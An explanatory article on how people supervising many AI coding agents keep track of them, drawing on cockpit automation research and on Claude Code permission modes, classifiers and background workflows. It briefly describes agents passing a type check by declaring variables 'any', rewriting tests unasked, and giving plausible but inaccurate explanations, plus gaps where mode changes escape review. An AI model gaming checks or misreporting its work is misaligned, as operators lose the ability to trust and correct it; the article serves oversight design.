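# Operator awareness in multi-agent AI systems: what people supervising many agents can see, count and understand

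## What does it mean to know what a fleet of AI agents is doing?

Operator awareness is a supervisor's knowledge of what an automated system is doing, what that means for the job, and what will probably happen next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined it since the 1980s in pilots, air traffic controllers and power plant crews. It now matters in office work too, because one person can set many AI agents to work at once.

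Software developers already do this daily. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Eight usually had three conversations going at once, and one had sent small, separate jobs to 20. One person can run many more agents when software hands out the work. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, can run tens to hundreds of agents from a single conversation, according to the company's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. The programmer Jarred Sumner used it to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into another programming language in eleven days. At one stage hundreds of agents were writing files in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. Someone with three terminal windows can read them in turn, but with hundreds of agents, most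 of the work happens out of sight of the person who asked for it and is still responsible for the result.

### One request, forty files

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) define a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own to accomplish a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. They exclude programs that only complete a line of code as the programmer types. A coding agent's tools let it read and change files, run tests or search the web.

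In a hypothetical example, a company wants to convert 40 files from JavaScript to TypeScript, a version of the language in which programmers declare what kind of data each variable holds. One employee, the operator, starts the job, supervises it and is responsible for it. The operator opens a session, one continuing conversation with an agent, and types the request. A run is everything from that request to the final report.

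An orchestrator, which may be an agent or a script, then divides the task. It finds the 40 files and starts a worker, an agent assigned part of the task, for each one. (In Claude Code, most workers are called "subagents".) Each worker gets written instructions and its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The worker on file 12 therefore has no information about file 31 unless a message or a shared file supplies it. The workers run in parallel, but there may be a limit on how many run at once. In a scripted run, Claude Code runs at most 16 at a time by default, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, and the other files wait. Each worker reads its file, rewrites it, runs a type checker, fixes any errors and returns a short result. More workers may then review the rewritten files, which is one reason the number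 of workers can differ from the number of files.

When a worker stops responding, Claude Code ends that attempt and starts another from the same instructions. Anthropic notes that the new attempt begins without the record of the old one, but any changes the old one made to files remain. At the end, the orchestrator combines the results, and the operator reads a single report of how many files were migrated and how many need attention.

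The trace behind the report is the recorded sequence of every agent's messages, tool calls and results. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single user task. If each of the 40 workers produced that much, the trace would hold 480 actions and 128,000 words, which would take about nine hours to read at the average adult speed of 238 words a minute. Few operators will spend that long reading it, so what they know about the run depends heavily on what their tools select from the trace and display.

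### Who holds the plan

What an operator can find out depends partly on the kind of orchestrator that divided the work, which the example doesn't specify. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* compares Claude Code's four arrangements by who coordinates the work, whether the workers talk to each other and whether they work on the same files. For operator awareness, the useful comparison is where the plan is kept and where results go before the final report.

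| Arrangement | Who holds the plan | Where intermediate results go | Where the operator can check |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Subagents | The main agent, deciding turn by turn | Into the main agent's context window, as summaries | A task list inside the session |
| Independent sessions | The operator | Into each session's own conversation | One screen with a row for each session |
| Agent team | A lead agent, deciding turn by turn | Onto a shared task list and into messages between agents | A panel of teammates in the lead's session |
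| Scripted workflow | A script, usually one that the agent wrote | Into the script's variables | A progress view with phases and agent counts |

With subagents, the operator talks to one main agent, which delegates pieces of the job. Anthropic explains that each subagent works in its own context window and returns only a summary, to keep search results and logs out of the main conversation. This also removes detail that the operator might have wanted. The operator has no complete plan to read beforehand either, because the main agent decides what to start next as results come in. Anthropic recommends subagents for a few tasks at a time, so 40 files would be hard to handle this way.

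With independent sessions, the operator divides the work, for example by opening four sessions and giving each ten files. A session view then lists the sessions and their current state. In Claude Code's version, called agent view, each row shows a session's name, current activity and age, and sessions that need an answer appear near the top. Anthropic notes that the subagents and teammates a session starts do not get their own rows. One row may therefore represent a single agent or a whole group.

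An agent team, still an experimental feature, consists of a lead and several teammates, each a full session. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how the lead puts tasks on a shared list, teammates claim them, and all of them can message each other directly. The operator can also message any teammate. Claude Code does not give teammates separate copies of the files, and two teammates who edit the same file overwrite each other's work, so someone has to divide the 40 files carefully. The list can also be out of date, because teammates sometimes finish a task without marking it completed.

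The 40-file migration fits a scripted workflow best. The agent writes a short program containing the job's loops and branches, and Claude Code runs it in the background. An operator can read the program before approving the run, which makes the plan unusually easy to inspect. Intermediate results are easier to miss because only the final answer enters the conversation. To see them, the operator can open the progress view and select a phase, then a worker, to see its instructions, recent tool calls and result. The operator cannot give the script new input during a run. A run pauses by itself only for permission requests and usage limits, and Anthropic advises anyone who wants to sign off between stages to run each stage as a separate workflow.

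### Perceiving, understanding, predicting

The engineer Mica Endsley gave the first formal definition of "situation awareness" in 1988, and her model remains the most widely cited. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation within some span of time and space, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the process of acquiring it. By this definition, a dashboard helps an operator acquire awareness, but the awareness itself is what the operator knows after using it.

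In the migration, one question at the level of perception is which workers are active now. The operator can answer it directly from a session or progress view that lists the workers and is up to date.

Comprehension requires the operator to combine facts, for example to tell whether two workers are making conflicting edits. Suppose the worker on file 12 renames a data type that file 31 depends on, while another worker is editing file 31. Both workers' rows correctly read "working". Separate copies of the files would stop the workers from overwriting each other, but the conflict would still surface when someone combined the copies. To anticipate the conflict, the operator has to know what each worker is changing and how the two files relate.

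At the level of projection, the operator might ask which worker will need an answer next. A good guess draws on the other two levels. For example, the operator might see that one worker has failed the same check twice, and understand that the check concerns a naming rule and that only the operator knows which rule the company prefers. The operator can then tell the worker which rule to use before it stops. With only the list of states, the operator would not find out until the worker's row changed to "needs input", when the worker was already idle.

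Critics of the concept say it involves circular reasoning. An investigator infers from a bad decision that the operator had lost awareness, then cites the lost awareness to explain the decision. This criticism is fair when the explanation is constructed after an accident. It is less convincing when researchers ask operators what they know, compare the answers with the actual state of the system, and only then look at how well the work went.

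### During the run and afterwards

An operator needs different knowledge at different times. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four forms of oversight work. Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the task with it, monitored it in real time, and reviewed the result afterward. The distinction between monitoring and review matters most for knowing what agents are doing. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were regular users of agents, so the interviews show that people do these things but not how common they are among operators in general.

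While the migration runs, the operator can still stop a worker, answer a question or correct an instruction. To do that, the operator needs current information about every worker, but it doesn't have to be detailed. Three days later a page of the company's website breaks, and the operator wants to know which worker changed a particular line, on whose instruction and from what input. This requires provenance, the record of how a result came about. A display reading "31 of 40 done" was useful during the run but is no help with this, while a full trace may contain the answer, though it is impractical to read live.

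A final report can omit a worker's permanent failure. In the sample script that Anthropic publishes, a worker that fails permanently leaves an empty value in the list of results, and the last line removes empty values before returning the list. If the migration script followed that pattern and added no count of its own, its final report would cover 39 files and might not mention the fortieth. An operator watching the progress view could have seen the failure as it happened, but one who read only the report would have to notice that the total was one short.

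### Progressing and right

An operator can also know that work is progressing without knowing whether it is correct, because states, counts and phases describe only progress. To judge correctness, the operator has to read the files or rely on a check good enough to replace reading them.

An agent's work can pass a check and still be wrong, but some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was right. In the migration, the obvious test is the type checker, and a worker can satisfy it easily by declaring variables as "any", a TypeScript type that turns off checking for those values. All 40 workers could finish and have their files pass, yet the company would have gained almost nothing from changing languages. A second group of workers that reviews the files may catch this. The operator then has better evidence, but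 it is still an agent's summary, and the operator still has to decide how far to rely on it.

A small experiment suggests that knowing more about agents' progress does not automatically make people feel more in control. Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool that combines a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard, and had 16 developers do matched coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and reported that keeping track took less effort. Their ratings of how much control they had and how well they had redirected the agents did not improve significantly. The sample is too small to rule out a modest gain, and the ratings do not measure whether the code was correct. Still, the result fits the distinction between keeping up with agents and feeling able to correct them.

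An operator can be wrong about the state of a run as well as its quality, and aviation researchers have terms for two ways this happens. Woods and Sarter (1998), writing about airline cockpits in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use "automation surprise" to mean an automated system's action, or failure to act, that its operator did not expect. Mode confusion, which the computer scientist Heimdahl describes among pilots, is the belief that a system is in one mode when it is in another. A mode is a state that changes how the system responds to the same input. The operator of the migration would experience an automation surprise if they found that the workers had rewritten the company's tests along with the 40 files. They would experience mode confusion if they typed a casual suggestion to a worker they believed was still drafting a plan, when it had already begun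 to edit.

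## What did research on cockpits find about automation that surprises its operators?

Airline pilots became supervisors of automation decades before programmers did. In the 1980s airlines began flying aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replaced most of the dials. Pilots enter the route, altitudes and speeds into a flight management system, then monitor the system, which can fly the route with little help.

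In surveys that the psychologist Earl Wiener ran in 1986 and 1987, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. About 20% said it had modes or features they did not understand. The ratings did not show what had surprised the pilots, so Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, set out to collect examples.

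### What pilots reported

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a questionnaire that asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline for detailed accounts of times when the flight management system had surprised them. The 135 who replied had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average. The 15% response rate is too low to show how common surprises were, but the replies do show what they were like.

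In one case, air traffic controllers told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the planned start of the descent, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. The computer was working normally, following an altitude entry that the pilots had stopped thinking about.

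Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, a pilot had set the aircraft to climb or descend at a fixed rate, and that rate pushed the airspeed outside its target range. The system then switched to a mode that protects the airspeed, which could sharply change the rate of climb or descent. Problems with data entry accounted for 54 reports. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same entry, and pilots could not tell from the message "Invalid Entry" which format was right.

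Sarter and Woods also watched 15 training sessions for ten crews moving to the 737-300. The crews soon learned the standard procedures. In the later sessions, their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together, the same kinds of difficulty that experienced pilots had reported.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

To test this more directly, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. The researchers designed events and questions to reveal what the pilots knew about the automation at the time.

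Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks, which mostly required them to predict what the system would do or to handle something unusual.

In one study, researchers asked 20 pilots just before takeoff how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. During a takeoff, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward to full takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back below 64 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it, though three of those 16 realized their mistake when prompted. Of the four who answered correctly at once, one believed disconnecting it was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. Because the pilots described the maneuver without performing it,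 the result shows only what they knew, and some might have coped by holding the throttles back by hand.

Another event tested whether pilots would notice the loss of the glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The researchers cut off the signal during the final approach, and the glideslope indicator and guidance bars vanished from the display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the researchers did not time them precisely. Sarter and Woods concluded that making a symbol disappear is a poor way to alert pilots to a problem.

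The more and less experienced pilots differed markedly on only three tasks. Some pilots were surprised by the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can get by for years with a few familiar methods, so these gaps rarely show. If so, an operator's confidence is weak evidence of what they understand, and surveys that ask pilots to rate their own understanding will underestimate the gaps.

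Five of the six less experienced pilots at least once entered a new target, such as an altitude, without turning on the mode that would act on it, and then wondered why the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods contrast this with talking to a human colleague, who would understand that someone who mentions a new altitude wants to go there.

### Why the surprises happened

Woods and Sarter later concluded that automation is most likely to surprise its operator when three conditions coincide: it acts without having just been instructed to, the operator has an incomplete mental model of how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A mental model is the operator's idea of how the system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do.

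In the missed descent, the computer was applying an instruction that the crew had given much earlier. The crew did not connect the old cruising altitude with the start of the descent, and no display showed them the connection. The combination matters because either understanding the rule or seeing a clear warning could have been enough for them to avoid the mistake.

Weak feedback also makes crews slower to notice that they have misunderstood the automation. According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally find out when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off, rather than from the displays that show the automation's state. By then they may have little time left to recover.

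These findings came mainly from one type of aircraft, so the researchers turned to the Airbus A320, which gives its automation more authority. Woods and Sarter (1997) collected A320 pilots' accounts of surprises in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*. Sarter and Woods (2000) then tested pilots on full simulated flights in a study of the same name. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also had more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the automation was more independent and its parts more closely linked.

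The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, examined 76 accidents and serious incidents that occurred during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997. In 20% of them, poor interaction between the crew and the automatic flight systems was one of the causes. Crews either did not know which mode was active or were unfamiliar with the system. Because the sample included only flights that went wrong, the percentage does not measure the risk of an ordinary flight. Woods and Sarter stress that most breakdowns between crews and automation have no significant consequences, often because the pilots' expertise makes up for them.

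Still, the gaps in knowledge extended beyond a few simulators. A 1996 review by the US aviation regulator found that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of the automation's capabilities and limitations, as the journalist David Learmount reported at the time. The review attributed this to ineffective training and a lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design.

### Mode changes that nobody commanded

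Research on mode errors began with simple devices such as word processors. A user might type a letter while the program was treating letters as commands, and the program would do something unwanted. Such an error requires the user to act, but a modern autopilot can also change modes by itself, so a pilot can get into trouble by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods therefore define "mode awareness" to include anticipating what the automation will do next, as well as knowing its current mode.

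An indirect mode change is one the system makes without a direct command from the operator. It can result from the system's internal logic, conditions it has sensed, or an input the operator meant for something else. Sarter and Woods illustrate this with the crash of an Airbus A320 near Bangalore, India, in 1990. During the approach, the aircraft entered "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the autopilot keeps up speed by lowering the nose. A pilot could select this mode deliberately, but it also engaged if the pilot chose a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods believe the mode engaged in this second way and that the crew, who were not expecting a mode change, did not notice it until ten seconds before impact.

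Their account relies on a report in a trade magazine. The Indian court of inquiry agreed that the aircraft had been in open descent but could not determine why the mode had engaged. The crash shows how dangerous the wrong mode can be, and the indirect change remains a plausible explanation of why it engaged.

The evidence is firmer for Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit a seawall at San Francisco in 2013, killing three passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had unintentionally turned off automatic airspeed control. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected a mode that made it start climbing toward a higher altitude set earlier. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. In that mode, this had the side effect of switching the autothrottle to "hold", in which it no longer maintained speed. The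 pilot expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly, and the crew noticed the falling speed too late. The investigators also blamed the crew's handling of the approach and inadequate monitoring, so the mode change was one cause among several.

### Finding the surprise before a pilot does

Simulator studies find only the surprises that occur during the test. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), the computer scientist John Rushby proposed searching for surprises systematically. He describes the machine and the operator's idea of it as two state diagrams, which list the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A program then runs both diagrams through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they no longer match.

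Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated two-hour missions. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, entered that altitude, which armed "altitude capture", the function that makes the aircraft stop climbing at the chosen height. As the aircraft came close, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. That canceled the leveling maneuver, and with capture disarmed, nothing remained to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed its assigned altitude. It leveled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that capture was no longer armed had been that the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small window.

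To model the autopilot, Rushby needed only two variables. One is the pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs or levels off and has four possible values. The other records whether capture is armed. The pilot's mental model is simpler still. It has one variable, which becomes true when the pilot arms capture and false when the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot disarms capture. The two models agree as long as this condition holds:

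*pilot expects the aircraft to level off = (capture is armed OR the pitch mode is "altitude capture")*

The program searches for a sequence of events that breaks the condition, and three events are enough.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects it to level off? | Will it level off? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
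| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

Rushby's program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time. The second event, when the aircraft nears the chosen altitude, matters most because it disarms capture while the aircraft is still going to level off, as the pilot expects. Selecting vertical speed was harmless a few seconds earlier, but now it will stop the aircraft from leveling off.

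Fixing the design was harder than finding the fault. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson and a colleague had analyzed the same incident by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby tested that change, the program found a new mismatch, in which a pilot who told the aircraft to hold its current altitude would disarm capture without realizing it. Rushby fixed this, and the program then found that if the pilot tried to cancel capture by pressing its button again after the aircraft had begun to level off, the aircraft would level off anyway. The two diagrams matched in every case only after a further change.

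Rushby also modeled an operator who sometimes forgets whether capture is armed. This produced many errors, which disappeared when Rushby added a light that shows whether capture is armed and assumed that the pilot checks it before every action. The light therefore helps if pilots check it, but the method can't establish whether they will.

The approach has other limits. Nobody can read a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby used a plausible one. He also did not claim that the diagram of the autopilot matched the real aircraft in every detail. The method leaves out attention and workload, but it covers every sequence the two diagrams allow, including those a test pilot might never try.

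### Monitoring and lost skill

Even with a better display, operators need the skill to interpret it. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an automated system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may become. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including stepping in when something goes wrong. As "The ironies of human factors" (2025) summarizes part of her argument, an unskilled person can't monitor a system well because they wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

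But automation also takes away the practice that maintains skill. After years of watching a machine control a process, an operator who used to do it by hand may be out of practice when the machine fails. The task is also likely to be unusually difficult then, since it's one the automation couldn't handle. Bainbridge added that even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

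Some pilots notice the loss of skill in themselves. In a survey published by the Flight Safety Foundation, 33% of 105 responses to a question about automation described declining flying skills as a significant issue. One pilot wrote that they had become more dependent on the automation as they flew less by hand. These responses are opinions and don't measure how well anyone flies, and people worried about automation may have been more likely to raise the subject.

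*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested in a laboratory whether automation also reduces awareness. Participants did a car navigation task with a computer adviser, whose help ranged from none to full automation, in which the computer made the decisions. The adviser then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had relied on full automation had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels, where people still took part in the decisions.

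The groups using automation perceived the basic facts about as well as the others, but they understood less of what those facts meant. All the participants could see the same information, so missing data can't explain the difference. Endsley and Kiris attribute it mainly to the shift from making decisions to monitoring the system's decisions. A dashboard may not solve this problem, because people may see everything on it and still understand less than if they had done some of the work.

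A single laboratory task is weak evidence, but later studies found a similar pattern. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved and, less consistently, workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These declines were most likely when automation went from helping people analyze information to choosing an action for them. Not every experiment measured all four outcomes, so the evidence is stronger for some trends than for others.

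The meta-analysis presents designers with a trade-off between performance in routine work and operator awareness. If the automation rarely fails and its failures do little harm, the gain in routine work may be worth some loss of awareness. The trade is less likely to be worthwhile when a rare failure would do serious harm and only the operator can prevent it. Coding agents are well past the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues identified, since they choose actions and carry them out.

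### What helped

Sarter and Woods's most direct suggestion to designers and airlines was to build systems with fewer and simpler modes. They also proposed training pilots on unusual situations, signaling mode changes by sound or touch, and displaying a history of the automation's past and expected behavior. They were more cautious about requiring everyone's consent before a change takes effect. That would keep the whole crew informed, but if people have to check every input, the automation no longer saves them much work. The cockpit studies did not test these proposals.

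Researchers have since run experiments on a related idea, agent transparency. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory based a 2014 model of it on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The display first shows the agent's goals, current state and plan. It then adds the reasons for the plan, including the constraints the agent considered. Finally, it shows what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain that is. In the migration from JavaScript to TypeScript, an ordinary status display would show only "working" for a worker. A transparent display might show that the worker is rewriting file 12, that it is renaming a data type because the old name breaks a company rule, and that the change will probably affect file 31.

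Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested this model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants supervised a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent suggested two plans and recommended one. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked information that the participant had, such as the commander's intentions. Each participant used three versions of the display. The simplest showed basic information about the plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest added projections and uncertainty.

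People made better choices when the display showed more information. They also trusted the agent more, but did not simply accept whatever it recommended. Their workload and response times did not rise, even though extra information takes time to read. However, the task suited transparency well, because participants had two plans, knew they had to choose between them, and had the facts needed to catch the agent's mistakes. An operator of AI agents often has to notice first that there is a decision to make.

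Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found that transparency tended to help operators across the 17 experiments they reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. The results were most promising when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents. In those tasks, awareness and performance often improved without an increase in mental workload. But the effects varied with the task, the type of agent, and how well designers had integrated the new information into the main display.

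### What is different about language-model agents

Rushby's method depends on a list of states and rules. An autopilot in a given state always responds to a given input in the same way, so a program can work through all the possibilities. A language-model agent has no such list. Its next action depends on everything in its context window, and the same request can lead to different actions on different occasions, so no program can check every conversation the agent might have.

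The software around the model is more like an autopilot because it has definite states, such as whether a worker may edit files or must ask permission first. Designers could compare those states with what operators expect, as Rushby did, to find any sequence of clicks that leaves an operator thinking a worker will ask first when it won't. The comparison could not show which files the worker will edit once it has permission. An operator can predict that only from a rough sense of how agents tend to behave, which is less dependable than a rule.

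That sense is also harder to acquire with coding agents. Pilots train for each type of aircraft and practice emergencies in simulators, yet they still had large gaps in their knowledge. Most people who run coding agents have no comparable training. Their tools may also change more often than an airliner's software, and even three slightly different versions caused trouble for the pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey.

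Agents' mistakes can also be less visible than an aircraft's. Pilots seem to discover most surprises from the aircraft's behavior. If it climbs through its assigned altitude, for example, the altimeter shows this and an alarm sounds. But a file that an agent converted badly may look just like a good one and pass the type checker, so the operator may discover the mistake only when a customer complains.

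Operators of agents can often stop a run, read what happened and restore the old files, whereas a pilot can't pause a flight to work out what the autopilot is doing. Discovering a problem late then wastes some time and money. The exceptions are actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing customers or deleting a database that has no backup.

Language-model agents can also explain themselves in plain English, which seems to make Chen's kind of transparency easier to provide, but their explanations may be inaccurate. In the transparency experiments, the researchers controlled what the display said about a plan and could make sure it was accurate. An agent's explanation is itself generated text, and it may leave out something that influenced the action or give a plausible reason that played no part in it. An operator needs some way to compare the explanation with what the agent did before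 relying on it.

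## Which changes of mode can an operator of AI agents miss?

An operator can type the same request on two days and get one agent the first time and dozens the second, because a setting changed in between. Some settings determine who decides to start worker agents, and others determine which actions need the operator's permission.

The table shows what the request "Convert these 40 files to TypeScript" can start in Anthropic's Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work. Codex is a coding agent, and ChatGPT Work is an agent for longer tasks such as research and reports. Both companies often revise the rules for what a request can start, so the last column gives the date of the documentation.

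| Product and setting | What the request can start | As of |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, ultracode off | One agent, which may delegate to a few subagents | 26 October 2026 |
| Claude Code, with the word "ultracode" in the typed request | A scripted workflow for this task | 26 October 2026 |
| Claude Code, with the same word in a scheduled task | One agent, because the word has no effect there | 26 October 2026 |
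| Claude Code, ultracode on | One workflow or several, as Claude decides | 26 October 2026 |
| Codex on the operator's computer | One agent, unless the request or the project's instructions call for workers | 3 September 2026 |
| ChatGPT Work, most intelligence levels | One agent, unless the request calls for workers | 3 September 2026 |
| ChatGPT Work, Ultra level | One agent or several, as ChatGPT decides | 3 September 2026 |

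Operators can make such a change themselves, inherit it from an earlier setting, or have the software make it for them.

### Changes the operator makes

Typing "ultracode" in a request to Claude Code affects only that task, but turning on the setting of the same name makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantive task in the session. One request can become three workflows in a row, one to examine the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. Each request takes longer and uses more tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure usage.

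An operator who turns on ultracode may still miss one of its side effects: Claude Code stops showing its "Large workflow" warning. Normally, the warning appears when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is heading for more than 1.5 million tokens. It does not pause the run, but it directs the operator to the screen where they can stop it. Anthropic's reason for omitting the warning is that anyone who turns on ultracode has already agreed to large runs. That makes sense for someone who has just turned it on, but it is less convincing for someone who did so hours earlier and has forgotten, especially since large runs are most likely in ultracode sessions.

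The operator also cannot tell from the absence of a warning whether the run is small or ultracode is on. If the operator has chosen a size guideline, the warning threshold is the number of agents in that guideline instead of 25.

The guideline tells Claude how many agents to aim for, and an operator can set it to "small", for example. Claude Code passes this to the model as advice, and a request that calls for a different scale overrides it. An operator who chooses "small" and then asks for one worker per file could get 40 workers if there are 40 files. Separate limits in the software cap the number of agents, whatever the guideline. It is easy to mistake the guideline for one of these caps. An operator who does so knows which setting is on but misunderstands what it does, so this is a gap in their mental model rather than mode confusion in the strict sense.

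Permission modes determine what Claude Code may do without asking. As of 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the operator's place. In plan mode, Claude Code can explore the code but can't make edits until the operator approves a plan. The operator switches modes with a keyboard shortcut, and the status bar shows the current mode.

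Asking Claude in the conversation to change the permission mode does not work. An operator who types "go back to plan mode" and doesn't check the mode afterward can miss that the session is still in the old one. Some pilots made a similar mistake when they entered a new altitude without turning on the mode that would act on it. An operator can also change the mode by accident with one keystroke, because some requests for permission to run a command include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and also changes the rules for everything that follows.

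Permission modes can also interact with rules that the operator wrote earlier, such as one that allows every Python command to run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 43% of active terminal users had broad rules of this kind, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode ignores these rules because a Python command can do almost anything and would otherwise bypass the classifier. The rules apply again when the operator leaves auto mode. If an operator becomes worried about a run and switches from auto to Manual to check every action, Python commands that the classifier had been reviewing can then run without any review. Rushby's program searched for sequences like this one, in which each rule is sensible by itself and the mismatch appears only when they combine.

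### Settings that carry over

The operator may be working in a mode they chose weeks ago, or one a colleague chose for the whole project. Ultracode normally lasts for one session, but an entry in a settings file turns it on at the start of every session.

An operator's approval of one launch can also carry over to later ones. Depending on the permission mode, Claude Code may show a screen before a workflow starts, with the planned phases and options to read the script, start the run or cancel it. If the operator answers "Yes, and don't ask again" for a saved workflow, the screen no longer appears for that workflow in that project. Claude Code never shows the screen in runs without a person at the keyboard. In those runs, a permission rule can approve the launch, or the classifier can if the session is in auto mode.

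The starting permission mode can come from several files, and it isn't always the one the operator chose. Suppose an operator on a Pro plan has selected Manual in their personal settings, but the project's settings specify auto. Claude Code ignores "auto" in a project file, perhaps so that a downloaded project cannot loosen anyone's permissions. But it then uses its built-in default rather than the operator's personal setting, and on a Pro plan that default is auto. Under these rules, the session starts in auto mode even though the operator chose Manual. Settings files also use the word "default" for Manual mode, which adds to the difficulty.

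According to Anthropic, when the main agent is in auto mode, accepts edits automatically or bypasses permission checks, all its subagents inherit that mode. An operator who relaxes the rules for one quick job may therefore also relax them for every subagent that the main agent starts later in the session.

### Changes the software makes

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's built-in default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from Manual to auto mode. People who had already chosen a default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic wanted agents to work for longer with fewer interruptions. It also argued that permission prompts had become a poor safeguard, because users approved 97% of them, many probably by reflex.

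A new user can encounter both modes without changing a setting, because the first session after installation may start in Manual and the next in auto. In the terminal, a notice at the top of the screen explains the change, but only the first time. The default also depends on the subscription. As of 23 September, someone with a Pro plan at home and an Enterprise plan at work would start in auto at home and in Manual at work.

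Claude Code can also leave auto mode mid-session. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the operator, because the agent is not making progress on its own. An operator who thinks the session is still in auto mode loses time while it waits for an answer. It is more serious if the operator expects Claude Code to ask before each edit when it is in auto mode, because they may find that it has already made edits they never saw. The classifier is unlikely to prevent this, because it targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the operator's environment, and an ordinary edit to the wrong file is none of these.

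The software sometimes changes a worker's model too. If a workflow script requests a model that the operator's organization does not allow, the worker runs on a substitute. This lets the run continue within the organization's policy, but an operator who wanted a particularly capable model to review the 40 converted files might be relying on a weaker one.

### Runs that continue

A run of agents may continue after the operator closes the program, even though closing a program usually stops it. An operator who exits Claude Code during a workflow may see two options, "Move to background and exit" and "Exit and stop tasks". If the operator chooses the first, the conversation disappears from the screen but the agents keep working. This is useful for a long job, but the operator has to remember that it is still running.

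Turning off workflows in the settings doesn't stop a run either. It prevents new workflows, but Anthropic states that one already in progress "keeps going". It also disables the command that opens the main screen for watching and stopping workflows. The other documented way to manage a run is the progress line below the input box. An operator who wants everything to stop should therefore stop the run before turning off workflows.

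When a workflow reaches the operator's usage limit, it can pause and then restart by itself shortly after the limit resets, so that the affected workers do not fail. The progress line shows when the reset is due, but someone who saw the run stop in the evening and did not read that line might be surprised to find it finished in the morning.

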